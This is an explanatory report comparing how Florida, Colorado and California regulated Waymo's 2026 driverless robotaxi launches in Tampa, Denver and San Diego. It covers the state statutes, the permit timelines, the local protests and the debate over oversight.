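Airports and seaports have a limited exception. They may charge robotaxi companies reasonable fees for using their facilities, consistent with what they charge similar services, such as Uber and Lyft. They may also decide where the cars wait and where passengers get in. The exception does not mention banning robotaxis altogether. An airport might be able to do that because it controls its own property, but a company could argue that a flat refusal is one of the "other" requirements that the Legislature banned.

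In practice, Waymo sought an agreement with Tampa International Airport. Airport spokesman Joshua Gillin told a local reporter on 12 August 2026 that the two were still negotiating (Gomez, 2026, *Driverless cars have touched down in Tampa. Here's what to know*). Tesla had held no discussions with the airport. Two months later, Waymo dropped its waiting list in Tampa and opened to everyone in San Antonio on the same day, but it announced airport service only for San Antonio.

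### Waymo in Tampa, from mapping to public rides

Waymo announced its plans for Tampa in November 2025. In mid-December its white electric Jaguars were mapping the city's roads, according to FOX 13 News' *Waymo rolls out driverless cars on Tampa streets* (2025). Muller (2026) reported in *Axios Tampa Bay* in February that human drivers were operating the cars, so the headline was premature. Alan Clendenin, the chairman of Tampa's city council, told FOX 13 News that he had ridden in a Waymo for about 45 minutes in Los Angeles and found it "very interesting".

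In February 2026 Waymo trained police, fire and other emergency crews from Tampa and Hillsborough County to deal with its cars. A company spokesperson still had no date for public service. Muller thought Waymo was unlikely to meet obstacles like those in Boston and Seattle, where city leaders were proposing to ban autonomous vehicles. Tampa's mayor, Jane Castor, had welcomed the company, and Florida law had allowed such cars for more than a decade. Even a hostile mayor could not have banned them, only made Waymo's arrival less pleasant.

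On 9 July, the day after Waymo's announcement, DeVine (2026), in *Waymo expansion*, told viewers of the local FOX station that their next ride could arrive with nobody inside. By 12 August, Waymo was running driverless trips in Tampa for Alphabet employees, which Gomez described as the last stage before public service. The Business Observer's *Waymo's driverless taxis now picking up riders in Tampa* (2026) confirms that the first public rides took place on Tuesday, 1 September. On 14 October, Waymo opened the service to anyone with the app, according to its *From the road* (2026). The waiting list had lasted six weeks, compared with nearly six months in Dallas.

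Waymo decided when to take each of these steps, and city officials knew about them largely because the company chose to tell them. Brandon Campbell, the director of Tampa's mobility department, said Waymo had shown the city its timelines and planned service areas. He was not aware of any such meetings with Tesla, which had started its own driverless service in Tampa in early August. FOX 13 News' *Tesla Robotaxi launches driverless ride service in Tampa* put Tesla's initial service area at 25 to 45 square miles around downtown. The city considered both launches lawful, so how much notice it received depended on how willing each company was "to engage with us", as Campbell put it.

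Campbell said the city would keep monitoring reported crashes day to day, as it does for other traffic. Castor was more enthusiastic, saying in August that Tampa was excited to welcome technology that could make transportation safer and more accessible. In September she gave a supportive statement for Waymo's launch announcement. Hillsborough County's main part in the preparations was training for its emergency crews.

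### Arguments over Florida's light rules

Supporters of Florida's approach say an approval process would delay technology that could save lives. Irv Slosberg, whose daughter died in a traffic crash and who chairs the road safety group Dori Saves Lives, made this case when Waymo announced its Tampa plans. Gomez cited a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, which found that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers in the cities where they operated. Waymo itself reports 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. If these results hold in Tampa, waiting a year for a permit would mean more people hurt by human drivers.

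The 2019 act also had an economic motive. When DeSantis signed it, he said he wanted companies testing self-driving cars to move to Florida. Light rules make that easier, but they are not the only thing that attracts a company, since Waymo went to San Diego at the same time even though California requires two approvals.

Disabled passengers have a more immediate interest in a quick launch. Scott Young, who chairs the board of Lighthouse for the Blind & Low Vision, said in Waymo's October post that transportation was the greatest barrier to independence for his organization's clients. Many lost their sight later in life and now depend on relatives or friends to drive them.

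The safety figures are a good argument for Waymo but a weaker one for the statute, which applies equally to companies with much shorter records. Tesla relies on cameras alone, without the laser sensors that Waymo uses. Donald Slavik, a lawyer who has sued Tesla over its driver-assistance system, told Gomez that rainstorms and fog could cause problems for a camera-only system and asked what the cars would do in a hurricane. Each company in Florida decides what weather its cars may drive in, because no agency has to approve those conditions. Even Waymo's record comes largely from other cities and earlier vehicles. Its Tampa service uses its newest vehicle and driving system, and no state official had to decide whether the older results applied to them.

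Florida's 2019 act defines an automated driving system partly by its ability to do all the driving on a "sustained basis". In *Florida Opens Its Roads to Driverless Vehicles*, the law firm Baker Donelson noted that the act did not define that phrase. The firm also found the handling of traffic violations unclear, though it thought the act helped to settle who is responsible after a crash. The undefined phrase is unlikely to affect Waymo, whose cars drive themselves for whole trips, but it could matter for a system that drives only for short stretches.

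Florida reviews so little before launch that it depends heavily on what happens after something goes wrong, including lawsuits by injured people. As of June 2026, the attorney Smatko had found no reported decision by a Florida court on injuries from a crash involving a fully autonomous vehicle (*Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida*, 2026). A bill that year would have limited the liability of companies that make or develop advanced driving systems, and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances. It died in the Judiciary Committee in March (Florida Senate, *SB 1616*, 2026), so an injured person in Tampa can still sue under the existing rules.

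## Colorado's law on driverless cars and Waymo's start in Denver

In Colorado, a company can operate a driverless car without any agency's permission, as long as the car can obey the law. This rule is closer to Florida's than to Nevada's. The rules for paid rides are different. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission (PUC), which licenses taxis and other passenger carriers, was reportedly planning in March 2026 to license Waymo too. Waymo opened to the public in Denver on 1 September, but there is no readily available public record of which permit it held that day.

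### The 2017 act

Colorado's law comes from the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 17-213* (2017), which Senators Hill and Moreno sponsored. The governor signed it on 1 June 2017, according to Plural Policy's *Automated Driving Motor Vehicles* (2017). That was about two weeks before Nevada dropped its requirement for a human operator.

The main provision is section 42-4-242 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, *Automated driving systems* (2026). Its full title includes "safe harbor", a legal term for a rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions. The section allows a person to use an automated driving system, and its main condition is that the system be "capable of complying with every state and federal law" that applies to whatever it is controlling. A robotaxi's system does all the driving, so it must be able to stop at red lights, yield to pedestrians and follow every other law that applies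 to a car in traffic.

The second subsection exempts automated driving systems from rules that by their nature regulate a human driver, such as the driver's license requirement. Laws on the physical driving of a vehicle still apply, so Waymo's system needs no driver's license in Denver but has to keep to the speed limit.

The act is vague about who decides whether a system can obey the law. Subsection 1 does not mention a certificate, test or signed statement, so in practice the company decides. Nevada also relies on the company's word, but the company must put it in writing and file it with the DMV. A Colorado company that judged wrongly would lose the protection of the safe harbor, though someone would first have to show that its system could not comply.

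It could be hard to show that a driverless system is incapable of obeying traffic law. Westword's *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a Waymo got stuck among cones and lane closures in the middle of Colfax Avenue, one of Denver's main streets. One such failure would hardly prove the system incapable, any more than one bad turn would prove it of a human driver, and the act doesn't specify how many failures would be enough.

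Colorado's test in subsection 1 also has no direct equivalent of the minimal risk condition that Nevada and Florida both require. A Waymo that broke down in a traffic lane would have to follow the ordinary rules on stopping and blocking traffic, which may be stricter in some situations than a duty just to stop.

Colorado also left existing law to determine who pays after a crash. Under subsection 5, as reproduced in the Colorado Revised Statutes, liability for a crash with no human in control depends on state law, federal law and common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case. An injured passenger could therefore sue, but the 2017 act does not specify whether the operator, the carmaker or the software developer is liable.

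### Systems that need approval

Anyone who wants to test a system that cannot obey every applicable law must first get approval from both the Colorado State Patrol and the Colorado Department of Transportation. The agencies handle these approvals through a small task force of transportation and public safety officials.

Accounts of the task force's powers differ. The Sum & Substance's autumn 2025 article *As autonomous vehicles proliferate, Colorado officials debate the need for more regulation* said it must approve any autonomous vehicle seeking to test in Colorado. The Colorado Department of Transportation's website gives a similar impression by mentioning a process for highly automated vehicles in general. But the statute requires approval only for a system that is "not capable" of complying, and a legislative summary of a 2017 Senate committee hearing described the bill in the same way.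 Waymo maintains that its cars obey the law, so it had nothing to submit.

The department's director, Shoshana Lew, acknowledged in a late 2025 interview with the Denver Post that the task force played only an advisory role. Government Technology republished the story as *As Waymo Rolls in Denver, Colorado Lacks Oversight Agency*. Kay Kelly, the department's chief of innovative mobility, told legislators that the task force had identified data privacy, cybersecurity and the limits of the car's sensors as challenges, and that Waymo was handling them. The task force could raise such concerns with Waymo, but the company did not need its approval.

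The vehicles that went through the process included driverless shuttles serving a commuter rail stop in Denver and trucks that follow road crews to shield them from oncoming traffic. In 2021 the task force also supported a project by the French company EasyMile, which ran 10-passenger electric shuttles around the Colorado School of Mines in Golden.

The Golden project went badly. The shuttles seldom exceeded 10 mph, stalled at roundabouts, lacked the power to carry riders up hills and had several collisions. Students called them "toasters", and passengers found that walking was faster. The city ended the service in 2022 after less than a year. State review evidently did not guarantee a good result, though testing a limited technology in one small city is a reasonable use of that process.

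Colorado officials reviewed a shuttle that moved at a jogger's pace, while a robotaxi fleet covering most of Denver could start without their consent. Under the act, the need for approval depends on whether a vehicle can comply with the law, regardless of its speed or the size of the fleet.

Colorado's transportation department must report to a legislative committee by 1 September each year on the testing of automated driving systems in the state. Because the requirement refers to "testing", the department may not have to cover a commercial service once it is running.

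### What cities and state agencies may not do

The 2017 act also bars state agencies and local governments from setting standards for an automated driving system that differ from those for a human driver, according to the enrolled bill (the version sent to the governor). The stated reason is that people's daily lives take them through many jurisdictions, which makes the matter one of statewide concern.

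The bill as introduced would have barred local authorities from regulating or prohibiting these systems at all, but the final text bars them only from setting different standards. Denver can therefore enforce its ordinary rules against Waymo, for example by ticketing an illegally parked car. Nancy Kuhn, a spokeswoman for the city's transportation department, told The Colorado Sun (2026) that the company must follow all road and curbside rules "the same as every other vehicle".

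Florida's ban expressly covers taxes, fees and for-hire vehicle requirements, while Colorado's mentions only standards. If Denver charged a fee for each robotaxi trip, it could argue that the fee is not a standard for how the system drives. A court might disagree, particularly if the fee applied only to driverless cars.

The ban on state agencies setting different driving standards for automated systems may matter more to Waymo. If the PUC wanted Waymo's cars to pass a winter driving test before they carried passengers, Waymo could object that human taxi drivers don't have to pass one. An insurance requirement for all passenger carriers would be much easier to defend, because it would not set a separate driving standard for automated systems.

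Under Colorado's 2017 act, Waymo can drive anywhere in the state, and Denver could not have required an agreement as a condition of driving there. Chris Bonelli, a communications manager at Waymo, said that autonomous vehicles were technically already allowed throughout Colorado. State Patrol spokesperson Sherri Mendez said in August that Waymo "only has an agreement to operate in the city of Denver", which makes the law sound stricter than it is. Waymo chose its own boundaries, so Mendez may have been describing a working arrangement.

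### Two bills on trucks

The legislature has tried twice to require a human in some driverless vehicles, but neither bill was aimed at robotaxis. *House Bill 25-1122* would have required a human in commercial motor vehicles above roughly 26,000 pounds, such as semi-trucks, when an automated system was driving. The Teamsters union had approached two of the sponsors about the idea. The bill passed with 55 of 65 votes in the House and 27 of 35 in the Senate.

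Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill in May 2025, writing that no other state had such a mandate and that it would amount to a "first-in-the-nation prohibition" on testing and operating autonomous commercial vehicles. Supporters mostly cited safety, but Carl Smith of the SMART Transportation Division, a rail union, testified that driverless trucks would give trucking an unfair advantage over the railroads.

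The Colorado General Assembly passed a similar bill, HB 26-1286, in 2026. An earlier version set a penalty of $1,000 for a first offense and $2,000 for a second, doubling for each later offense. It would also have required someone in the driver's seat of any truck carrying hazardous materials. That version excluded light-duty vehicles, so it would not have affected Waymo's cars.

The bill's final outcome is less certain. It would have added a reference to a new trucking section at the start of section 42-4-242, but that reference is missing from the 2026 text published by the legal research service Counsel Stack. A second veto could explain this, but the act might also not yet have taken effect when the service copied the text.

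### Permission to carry paying passengers

Colorado's 2017 act covers driving and created no special permit for robotaxi companies. Nevada has such a permit, and Florida's ride-hailing law explicitly covers robotaxi networks. In Colorado, Waymo had to work within the PUC's existing rules for passenger carriers, which the state wrote for businesses with human drivers.

When Waymo began testing, it was unclear whether anyone would oversee the paid service. The Denver Post reported in late 2025 that no state agency provided independent oversight, and that the Colorado Department of Revenue did not respond to the newspaper's questions about licensing. Lew said only that the PUC and other agencies would "ultimately" work together to provide oversight.

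By March 2026, the PUC intended to license Waymo, require insurance and set other safety conditions, including reports of serious crashes, according to Hoodline's *Snow Or No, Waymo Robotaxis Set To Invade Denver Streets* (2026). PUC spokeswoman Megan Castle said the commission would formally step in after Waymo started carrying passengers. The article is an AI-assisted summary of another Denver Post story, so it is a weak source for the details of a legal requirement.

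Hoodline wrote that state regulators and local leaders would not approve full commercial service until they saw how the cars handled ice and snow. That claim is especially doubtful because local leaders had no power to withhold approval, and the 2017 act makes it hard for the PUC to demand better winter driving from a computer than from a person. Waymo opened in September, after a winter with unusually little snow.

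The published accounts of the launch leave out which permit Waymo applied for, whether it had one by 1 September and what conditions came with it. The best clue is in Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday*, which reported that Colorado taxi companies had challenged "part of" Waymo's state permitting, arguing that driverless vehicles create unfair competition and raise safety concerns. Waymo had therefore applied for something the taxi companies could oppose, and the wording suggests that other parts were not in dispute. Axios did not name the permit or report how the challenge ended.

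Axios also wrote that the launch would put driverless taxis on the streets "for paying customers". If Waymo did charge from the first day, it most likely had some form of PUC permission by then, since a large company under this much scrutiny would be unlikely to sell rides without it. Confirming this inference would require a PUC record.

The Colorado Public Utilities Commission (PUC) has several types of permit that Waymo might have used. Its *Transportation Rule 6020 Annual Report* (2025) covers taxis, luxury limousines, ride-hailing companies and contract carriers, which serve particular customers under contract. Waymo is more like a taxi company than a ride-hailing company, even though passengers order its cars through an app. It has no drivers and supplies the cars itself, while companies such as Uber and Lyft connect passengers with drivers who use their own cars.

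Taxi permits are fairly easy to get in Colorado's larger markets. Another section of the Colorado Revised Statutes requires a company to get a one-year permit before it operates or offers a "large-market taxicab service." The PUC "shall issue" the permit, with some exceptions, once the company completes the application, pays a fee and meets conditions that include financial responsibility, meaning proof that it can pay for the harm it causes. If Waymo took this route, the PUC would have had little room to refuse it merely because other taxi companies would lose business.

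A taxi service must get a permit before it starts, so the PUC's oversight has to begin before the first passengers board. In her statement, Castle may have meant that the PUC had no role while Waymo was testing and would supervise the company once service began. It is unclear whether the PUC would have counted Waymo's employees as passengers when they began riding in July. Waymo did not need the PUC's permission for the driving itself.

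### From a dozen test cars to public service

Waymo arrived in Denver on 2 September 2025 with about a dozen vehicles, a mix of Jaguars and the Zeekr vans it later named the Ojai. Human drivers operated them while Waymo mapped streets and met local officials, which Axios' *Waymo's self-driving vehicles debut in Denver* (2025) called an "exploratory phase." Waymo chose Denver partly for its ride-hailing market and partly for the law. The company told the Denver Post that it appreciated "Colorado's welcoming regulatory environment" and contrasted it with New York, where it could not operate until state law changed.

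The cars were still collecting data in December, and the next step was to let them drive themselves with an employee on board. Waymo had no date for that step, according to Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025). It was also asking community organizations, including the Colorado Center for the Blind and the motoring club AAA Colorado, for feedback on its plans.

The launch may have come later than Waymo first hoped. Westword's *No-mo drivers* reported that in September 2025 the company expected to open to the public "early in 2026". But a couple of months after the cars arrived, the Denver Post was already reporting late 2026 as the start of paid service, so Waymo either revised its estimate quickly or gave reporters different answers.

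On 8 July 2026, Waymo's employees were still behind the wheel in Denver. Spokesperson Sandy Karp told Westword that driverless rides would begin "in a matter of weeks", at first only for employees and only in certain neighborhoods, including River North, Baker and Cherry Creek. The Colorado Sun reported that day that the employee phase "is beginning", which was a little early if Karp's estimate was right. In the second half of August, the Sun wrote that Waymo's Ojais had been carrying employees for more than a month. These rides therefore began by about the third week of July, though some may have had a specialist in the driver's seat.

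By 18 August many of the cars were driving with nobody inside. Waymo invited local reporters for a short ride between two parks that day, and both Westword and The Colorado Sun found it smooth on the whole, though Westword noticed some jerky braking near pedestrians. Waymo had chosen the trip in advance, at least in Westword's case.

In August, Bonelli estimated the first service area at about 50 square miles. At the launch, Prentzel (2026), in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, put it at 60, as did Axios. The Colorado Sun described almost the same boundaries both times, from the University of Denver in the south to the junction of I-25 and U.S. 36 in the north, so the difference may be mostly rounding. Westword's "50-mile radius" is surely a slip for 50 square miles, since a circle that size would cover nearly 8,000 square miles.

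The service area included downtown and the city's main stadiums. Waymo ran dozens of Ojais there and planned to have hundreds in Colorado eventually. It did not announce how many people on the waiting list would get access at first. In an August survey by the Colorado Polling Institute, 58% of Denver voters who had never ridden in a self-driving taxi said they were unlikely to try one, and 32% said they were likely to.

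Denver International Airport was outside the service area. A year earlier, Waymo executive Suzanne Philion had told The Colorado Sun (2025) that the company "can't wait" to serve it. In August 2026 the airport was still "engaging in conversations with Waymo". To operate there, Waymo would have to get a permit and register as a commercial operator, as Uber and Lyft do. Waymo and the airport had not set a date at the launch.

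Denver owns the airport, which gives it bargaining power over Waymo there despite the ban on separate local rules. Besides the permit, distance was an obstacle, because the airport is well outside the city center and Waymo's Denver cars did not use freeways at first. The company told Westword that it planned to add both freeways and the airport within months of the launch.

### The dispute over oversight

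Kevin Bommer, director of the Colorado Municipal League, which represents the state's cities and towns, was the most direct critic of the arrangement. He told the Denver Post in late 2025 that the 2017 law gave "blanket approval" for driverless vehicles and left local governments almost no way to protect their communities. He argued that if they could not act, a state agency should. He said he did not know where to send a league member with a question for the state about these cars. He asked, "Who is in charge?" and suggested settling that before the cars went into service.

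At that stage, Denver's transportation officials did not know where Waymo kept and charged its cars. Neither the city nor the state could tell the newspaper whether the cars would share information about their riders, whether police might use their recordings or whether the company's cybersecurity was good enough. Privacy is a concern because the cameras inside the cars are always on. Waymo says its staff do not always watch the cameras, and that the microphones work only when a rider is talking to customer support.

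Polis welcomed the deployment in his written reply to the newspaper's questions. He said it fitted the state's aim of helping people travel faster and more safely, and that autonomous driving would improve safety if "done right". He did not say which agency would check that. In Waymo's launch announcement, he also said the electric cars would help Colorado get cleaner air sooner.

Lew considered the lack of regulatory oversight appropriate until self-driving vehicles were established, because they were "operating in a fairly controlled environment". She expected the federal government to deal with vehicle safety and "probably" with privacy and data-sharing. "Fairly controlled" was a fair description of a dozen test cars with employees aboard, and a search of Denver County Court records had found no speeding or obstruction violations by Waymo in its first two months. Her argument became much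 less persuasive in September 2026, when dozens of cars were carrying the public with nobody in the driver's seat.

PUC licensing would answer part of Bommer's question. Passengers could take complaints about paid rides to the PUC, which could also make sure the company was insured. Licensing would do less for a pedestrian worried about how an empty Waymo drives at a crosswalk, because the PUC licenses the passenger service and the 2017 act limits what it can require of the driving.

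Some people doubted that any agency could do much more. David Hildebrand, a philosophy professor at the University of Colorado Denver, thought that government employees might lack the expertise for oversight, and that even full access to a car's software might not explain why it made a particular decision. His argument is a good reason to doubt that officials could approve such a system by inspecting its code, but a weaker objection to judging the cars by their record on the road, which doesn't require understanding the software.

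Legislators took up driverless cars again after the launch. They were considering how to ticket the cars and what help disabled passengers may need to board them, according to Doerfler (2026) in *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars*.

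## California's two approvals for San Diego

Waymo needed two approvals before it could sell driverless rides in San Diego, and they came almost nine months apart. The California DMV decided whether the cars could drive there without a human driver. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers, then decided whether Waymo could charge for the rides. Of the four states, only California required an agency to be satisfied that the cars were safe enough before they went driverless.

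### From the DMV's approval to the first rides

Most of the dates below come from the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), in which the commission's staff approved the expansion. In an advice letter, a regulated company asks the commission to authorize something.

| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | California DMV approves a larger operational design domain and the Ojai | – |
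| 28 January 2026 | Waymo files Advice Letter 4 with the CPUC | 68 |
| 1 May 2026 | CPUC staff ask for more information | 93 |
| 15 May 2026 | Waymo files a supplement | 14 |
| 14 August 2026 | CPUC staff approve the expansion | 91 |
| 1 September 2026 | First public rides in San Diego | 18 |

The CPUC's approval came 266 days after the DMV's. Waymo filed with the CPUC 68 days after the DMV's approval, and the CPUC approved the filing 198 days later. Those 198 days include the two weeks the CPUC spent waiting for Waymo's answers.

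Waymo's earlier expansions went much faster. In January 2024, it filed eight days after the DMV added parts of Los Angeles to its domain, and CPUC staff approved the expansion 42 days later. In 2025, it filed nine days after the DMV added San José and waited 54 days for approval. The San Diego filing also covered a new vehicle, the Ojai, and Waymo had to describe how it would keep passengers safe in it, which may explain some of the extra time.

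By late February, CPUC staff had suspended the San Diego filing until 27 June. The CPUC says on its status page that staff often suspend advice letters to get more time for review, and that a suspension does not affect a company's existing permits. Staff were supposed to act by that date at the latest, but they approved the filing 48 days after it. Waymo's supplement in May probably gave them a new deadline.

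Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* that the approvals extend beyond San Diego to Sacramento, the rest of the Bay Area, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Waymo planned to expand gradually, starting with San Diego. If it later opens in Sacramento with the same vehicles and procedures, it should not need either approval again.

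### The DMV's test of "unreasonable risk"

A company that wants to run driverless cars as a regular service in California applies to the DMV for a deployment permit. It identifies in the application the operational design domain it designed the cars for. The DMV checks that the company has provided all the required information and certifications. The department must also be satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of causing a crash, death or injury, or of making an injury worse.

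Unlike Nevada's DMV, California's can therefore refuse a complete application if it considers the cars too dangerous. The test leaves a lot to officials' judgment because it sets no maximum crash rate and does not specify whether to compare the cars with an average human driver, a careful one or some other standard.

The deployment permit is valid only within the approved domain. When Waymo first applied to charge for driverless rides in 2022, its domain covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. The cars could drive there at any hour, in rain and fog, on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023). To add an area, Waymo must file an amended application and get the DMV's approval.

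The DMV's permit for testing with a safety driver is valid throughout the state, so Waymo could run such tests in San Diego before the DMV approved driverless operation there.

The DMV can also shrink a domain. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways throughout California after incidents in the Bay Area, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The ban included San Diego, where Waymo could still drive on other streets.

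### What the CPUC checks

The CPUC leaves driving safety to the DMV and focuses on passengers. It regulates robotaxi companies as charter-party carriers, a legal category that covers prearranged passenger transport and is separate from ride-hailing.

The commission has two pilot programs and two deployment programs for self-driving passenger service. Each pair includes one program with a safety driver and one without. Companies may carry passengers in all four but charge fares only in the deployment programs. Waymo therefore needed driverless deployment authority for its paid service in San Diego.

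The rules for deployment come from the CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service*, which the commission issued in 2020 and modified in 2021. A company must have a deployment permit from the DMV and insurance for the cars. It must also tell passengers that they are getting a driverless ride and let them decline. Its main document is a passenger safety plan, which must explain how the company will:

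- reduce the risks of riding without a driver
- prevent and respond to assault and harassment, if it offers rides shared by strangers
- deal with danger inside or outside the car, such as a hostile person
- teach passengers about the technology and safety procedures
- help passengers find the right car and get in and out safely
- let passengers contact the company during a ride and get a prompt, full answer
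- collect, answer and keep passengers' comments and complaints
- make these measures work for passengers with disabilities

Waymo's updated plan described features that could help meet these requirements. Passengers can sound the horn to locate their car, which is especially useful to someone who can't see it. They can also change the pickup point or use a prompt on the car's screen to report an urgent problem. If a trip can't continue, Waymo's support staff can arrange another car.

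Before approving the plan, staff asked for more detail on how Waymo would stop children from riding alone, since account holders in California must be at least 18, and how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo described age checks when people open an account, detection inside the car and penalties for breaking its terms of service. It also described its teams for handling incidents and its procedures for communicating with riders.

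The CPUC's review was more detailed than anything Florida required, but it was mainly a review of documents. In 2023 staff assessed whether Waymo's first plan was complete and whether its safety strategies were reasonable. In their 2026 approval, they found the updated plan "complete" and the supplement responsive to their questions. They may also have considered whether the new measures would work, but little in their findings indicates this.

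### Why the commissioners did not vote

The CPUC requires a Tier 3 advice letter for a company's first application to charge for driverless rides. Staff review the letter and draft a resolution, which the commissioners vote on in public. Waymo filed its first application on 12 December 2022, and the commissioners approved it 241 days later, on 10 August 2023.

Once a company has this authority, it needs only a Tier 2 letter to make a change that would "materially affect the approaches" in its passenger safety plan. Staff can approve the letter themselves if they only have to determine "as a technical matter" whether existing law or commission orders already allow the change.

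In 2023 the commissioners had to decide whether Waymo was ready to sell driverless rides. In 2026 staff had to decide only whether its revised plan met rules the commissioners had already adopted. The distinction makes legal sense, but it doesn't depend on how many people a change affects. The commissioners voted when Waymo wanted to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and part of a neighboring county, but not when it wanted to add San Diego, Sacramento and much of the area between Los Angeles and Mexico.

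Under the Tier 2 process, staff handled the San Diego filing only 43 days faster than the commission had handled the original application.

Opponents can sometimes appeal a staff decision to the commissioners. Several did so after staff approved Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles in March 2024, and the commissioners upheld the approval that June. An approval remains in effect during an appeal, so an appeal does not by itself delay a launch.

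San Francisco challenged the 2023 permit in court and lost in 2025. According to *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, a summary of the case by the law firm Perkins Coie, the city argued that the CPUC had considered only passengers and neglected the safety of everyone else. The appeal court found it reasonable for the CPUC to rely on the DMV, which knew far more about the safety of driverless cars. It also accepted the use of an advice letter for such a controversial permit. The ruling made it harder for San Diego's agencies to argue that the CPUC should examine road safety itself.

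### San Diego's objections

Anyone may protest an advice letter within 20 days. By the deadline of 17 February 2026, the CPUC had received two protests against Waymo's expansion, both from San Diego, and 29 responses supporting it. Supporters included the San Diego Regional Chamber of Commerce, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California. They expected fewer crashes and better transport for people who cannot drive.

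One protest came from the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxis. Its chief executive, Sharon Cooney, warned that stopped Waymo cars could block streets or trolley tracks. MTS also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi industry and that cities and counties should have a say in whether robotaxis came to their communities.

MTS pointed to a power outage in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped at intersections with dark traffic lights. Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC details in a filing two days after it applied for San Diego. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to arrive faster than staff could promptly answer them, and some cars stayed stopped. Waymo suspended its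 service about an hour later.

During the outage, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the CPUC's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo objected that the count included stops caused by congestion or other drivers. It also knew of only two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand.

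These figures make MTS's concern reasonable, though they don't establish how often a Waymo would block a trolley in San Diego. Trolleys can't steer around a stopped car, so a single car can delay a full trolley. Waymo said it had since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to tell its cars that an area had lost power.

The second protest came from MTS's Taxicab Advisory Committee, which asked the CPUC to reject the expansion. The committee argued that robotaxis would put drivers out of work and hurt small businesses. It also said that taxis already faced stricter local rules than ride-hailing companies, and that robotaxis without local regulation would make the competition even less fair.

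Waymo replied on 24 February that neither protest challenged the completeness of its application or the adequacy of its safety plan. It said the protests raised policy questions that the CPUC had already settled. Streetsblog California reported that cities asked for the power to approve robotaxis in 2020, and that the CPUC refused because it feared a "patchwork of local regulations" that could complicate trips between cities.

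Staff agreed with Waymo that the protests were not valid. The CPUC accepts a protest only on certain grounds, such as a serious error in the filing, a failure to give proper notice or a conflict with the law. A protest may also argue that a request is unjust or unreasonable, but not if that would reopen an earlier commission order. MTS might have had a valid protest if it had shown, for example, that Waymo's plan did not explain how blind passengers could contact the company.

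The staff considered the objections about road safety a matter for the DMV, and those about taxi competition and local control matters for the commission's general rulemaking on robotaxis. This was consistent with the rules but did little to help MTS, because the DMV had approved Waymo's larger domain 88 days before protests to the CPUC were due, and the rulemaking might not finish before Waymo launched in San Diego.

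MTS's concern about outages overlapped with the questions about disruptions that staff sent Waymo in May. But those questions focused on keeping riders safe, so Waymo could answer them fully without explaining how it would keep the trolley running. The supplement had its own shortened protest period, which ended on 28 May, and drew eight supportive responses and no protests.

### What Waymo could do between 8 July and 14 August

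When Waymo made its announcement on 8 July, it had held the DMV's permission for San Diego for more than seven months and could legally run the Ojai there with nobody aboard. It could not charge for driverless rides in the city until 14 August, when CPUC staff authorized paid service with immediate effect.

Waymo could probably have offered the public free rides in San Diego while its application to charge was pending. In 2023 it held a CPUC driverless pilot permit, which let it carry passengers throughout San Francisco for free without a safety driver. A company with this permit must tell the CPUC about a change to its domain within one business day, but it does not need to file an advice letter. This assumes that Waymo still held the permit in July 2026 and that its DMV authority for the pilot covered San Diego.

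Employee rides could come under the pilot program, or Waymo could argue that carrying its own staff to test its own cars was not passenger service. State law defines a charter-party carrier as someone who transports people "for compensation", which supports the second argument but does not settle it, because the CPUC's pilot programs also regulate free rides. In either case, the employee rides Waymo announced did not depend on the August approval.

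### How the four states compare before launch

| | California | Nevada | Colorado | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before driverless operation | DMV assesses whether the risk is unreasonable | DMV checks the company's documents | None if the system can obey the law | None |
| Review before paid rides | CPUC reviews the passenger safety plan | Nevada Transportation Authority decides on a permit | PUC licenses passenger carriers; Waymo's exact permit is unclear | None |
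| Service area for driving | DMV approves it | DMV certificate does not set one | Company chooses | Company chooses |
| Public right to object | Protest to the CPUC on limited grounds | Protest to the Nevada Transportation Authority | Taxi companies challenged part of Waymo's state permitting | No approval to protest |
| Local say | No power to approve or refuse the service | No local rules on the technology | No separate driving standards | No local taxes, fees or other requirements |

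California differs most from the other states in reviewing how the cars drive. The DMV could refuse to let a company with a weak safety record start in San Diego, which no agency could do in Tampa.

The approved service area also lets California officials respond to a specific problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that when the DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, the company restricted its freeway driving in other markets too. Waymo said the restriction outside California was temporary, to let it evaluate its performance. To resume freeway service in California, it had to work with the DMV and other state officials.

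The public's right to object is less useful than it looks. Californians could read Waymo's filing and respond to it, which people in Tampa could not do. But the agency that received the protests would not consider whether the cars might block a trolley, and San Diego's two protests had no visible effect on the outcome.

California is much closer to the other three states on local control. Airports aside, San Diego could not refuse Waymo, and neither could Las Vegas, Denver or Tampa.

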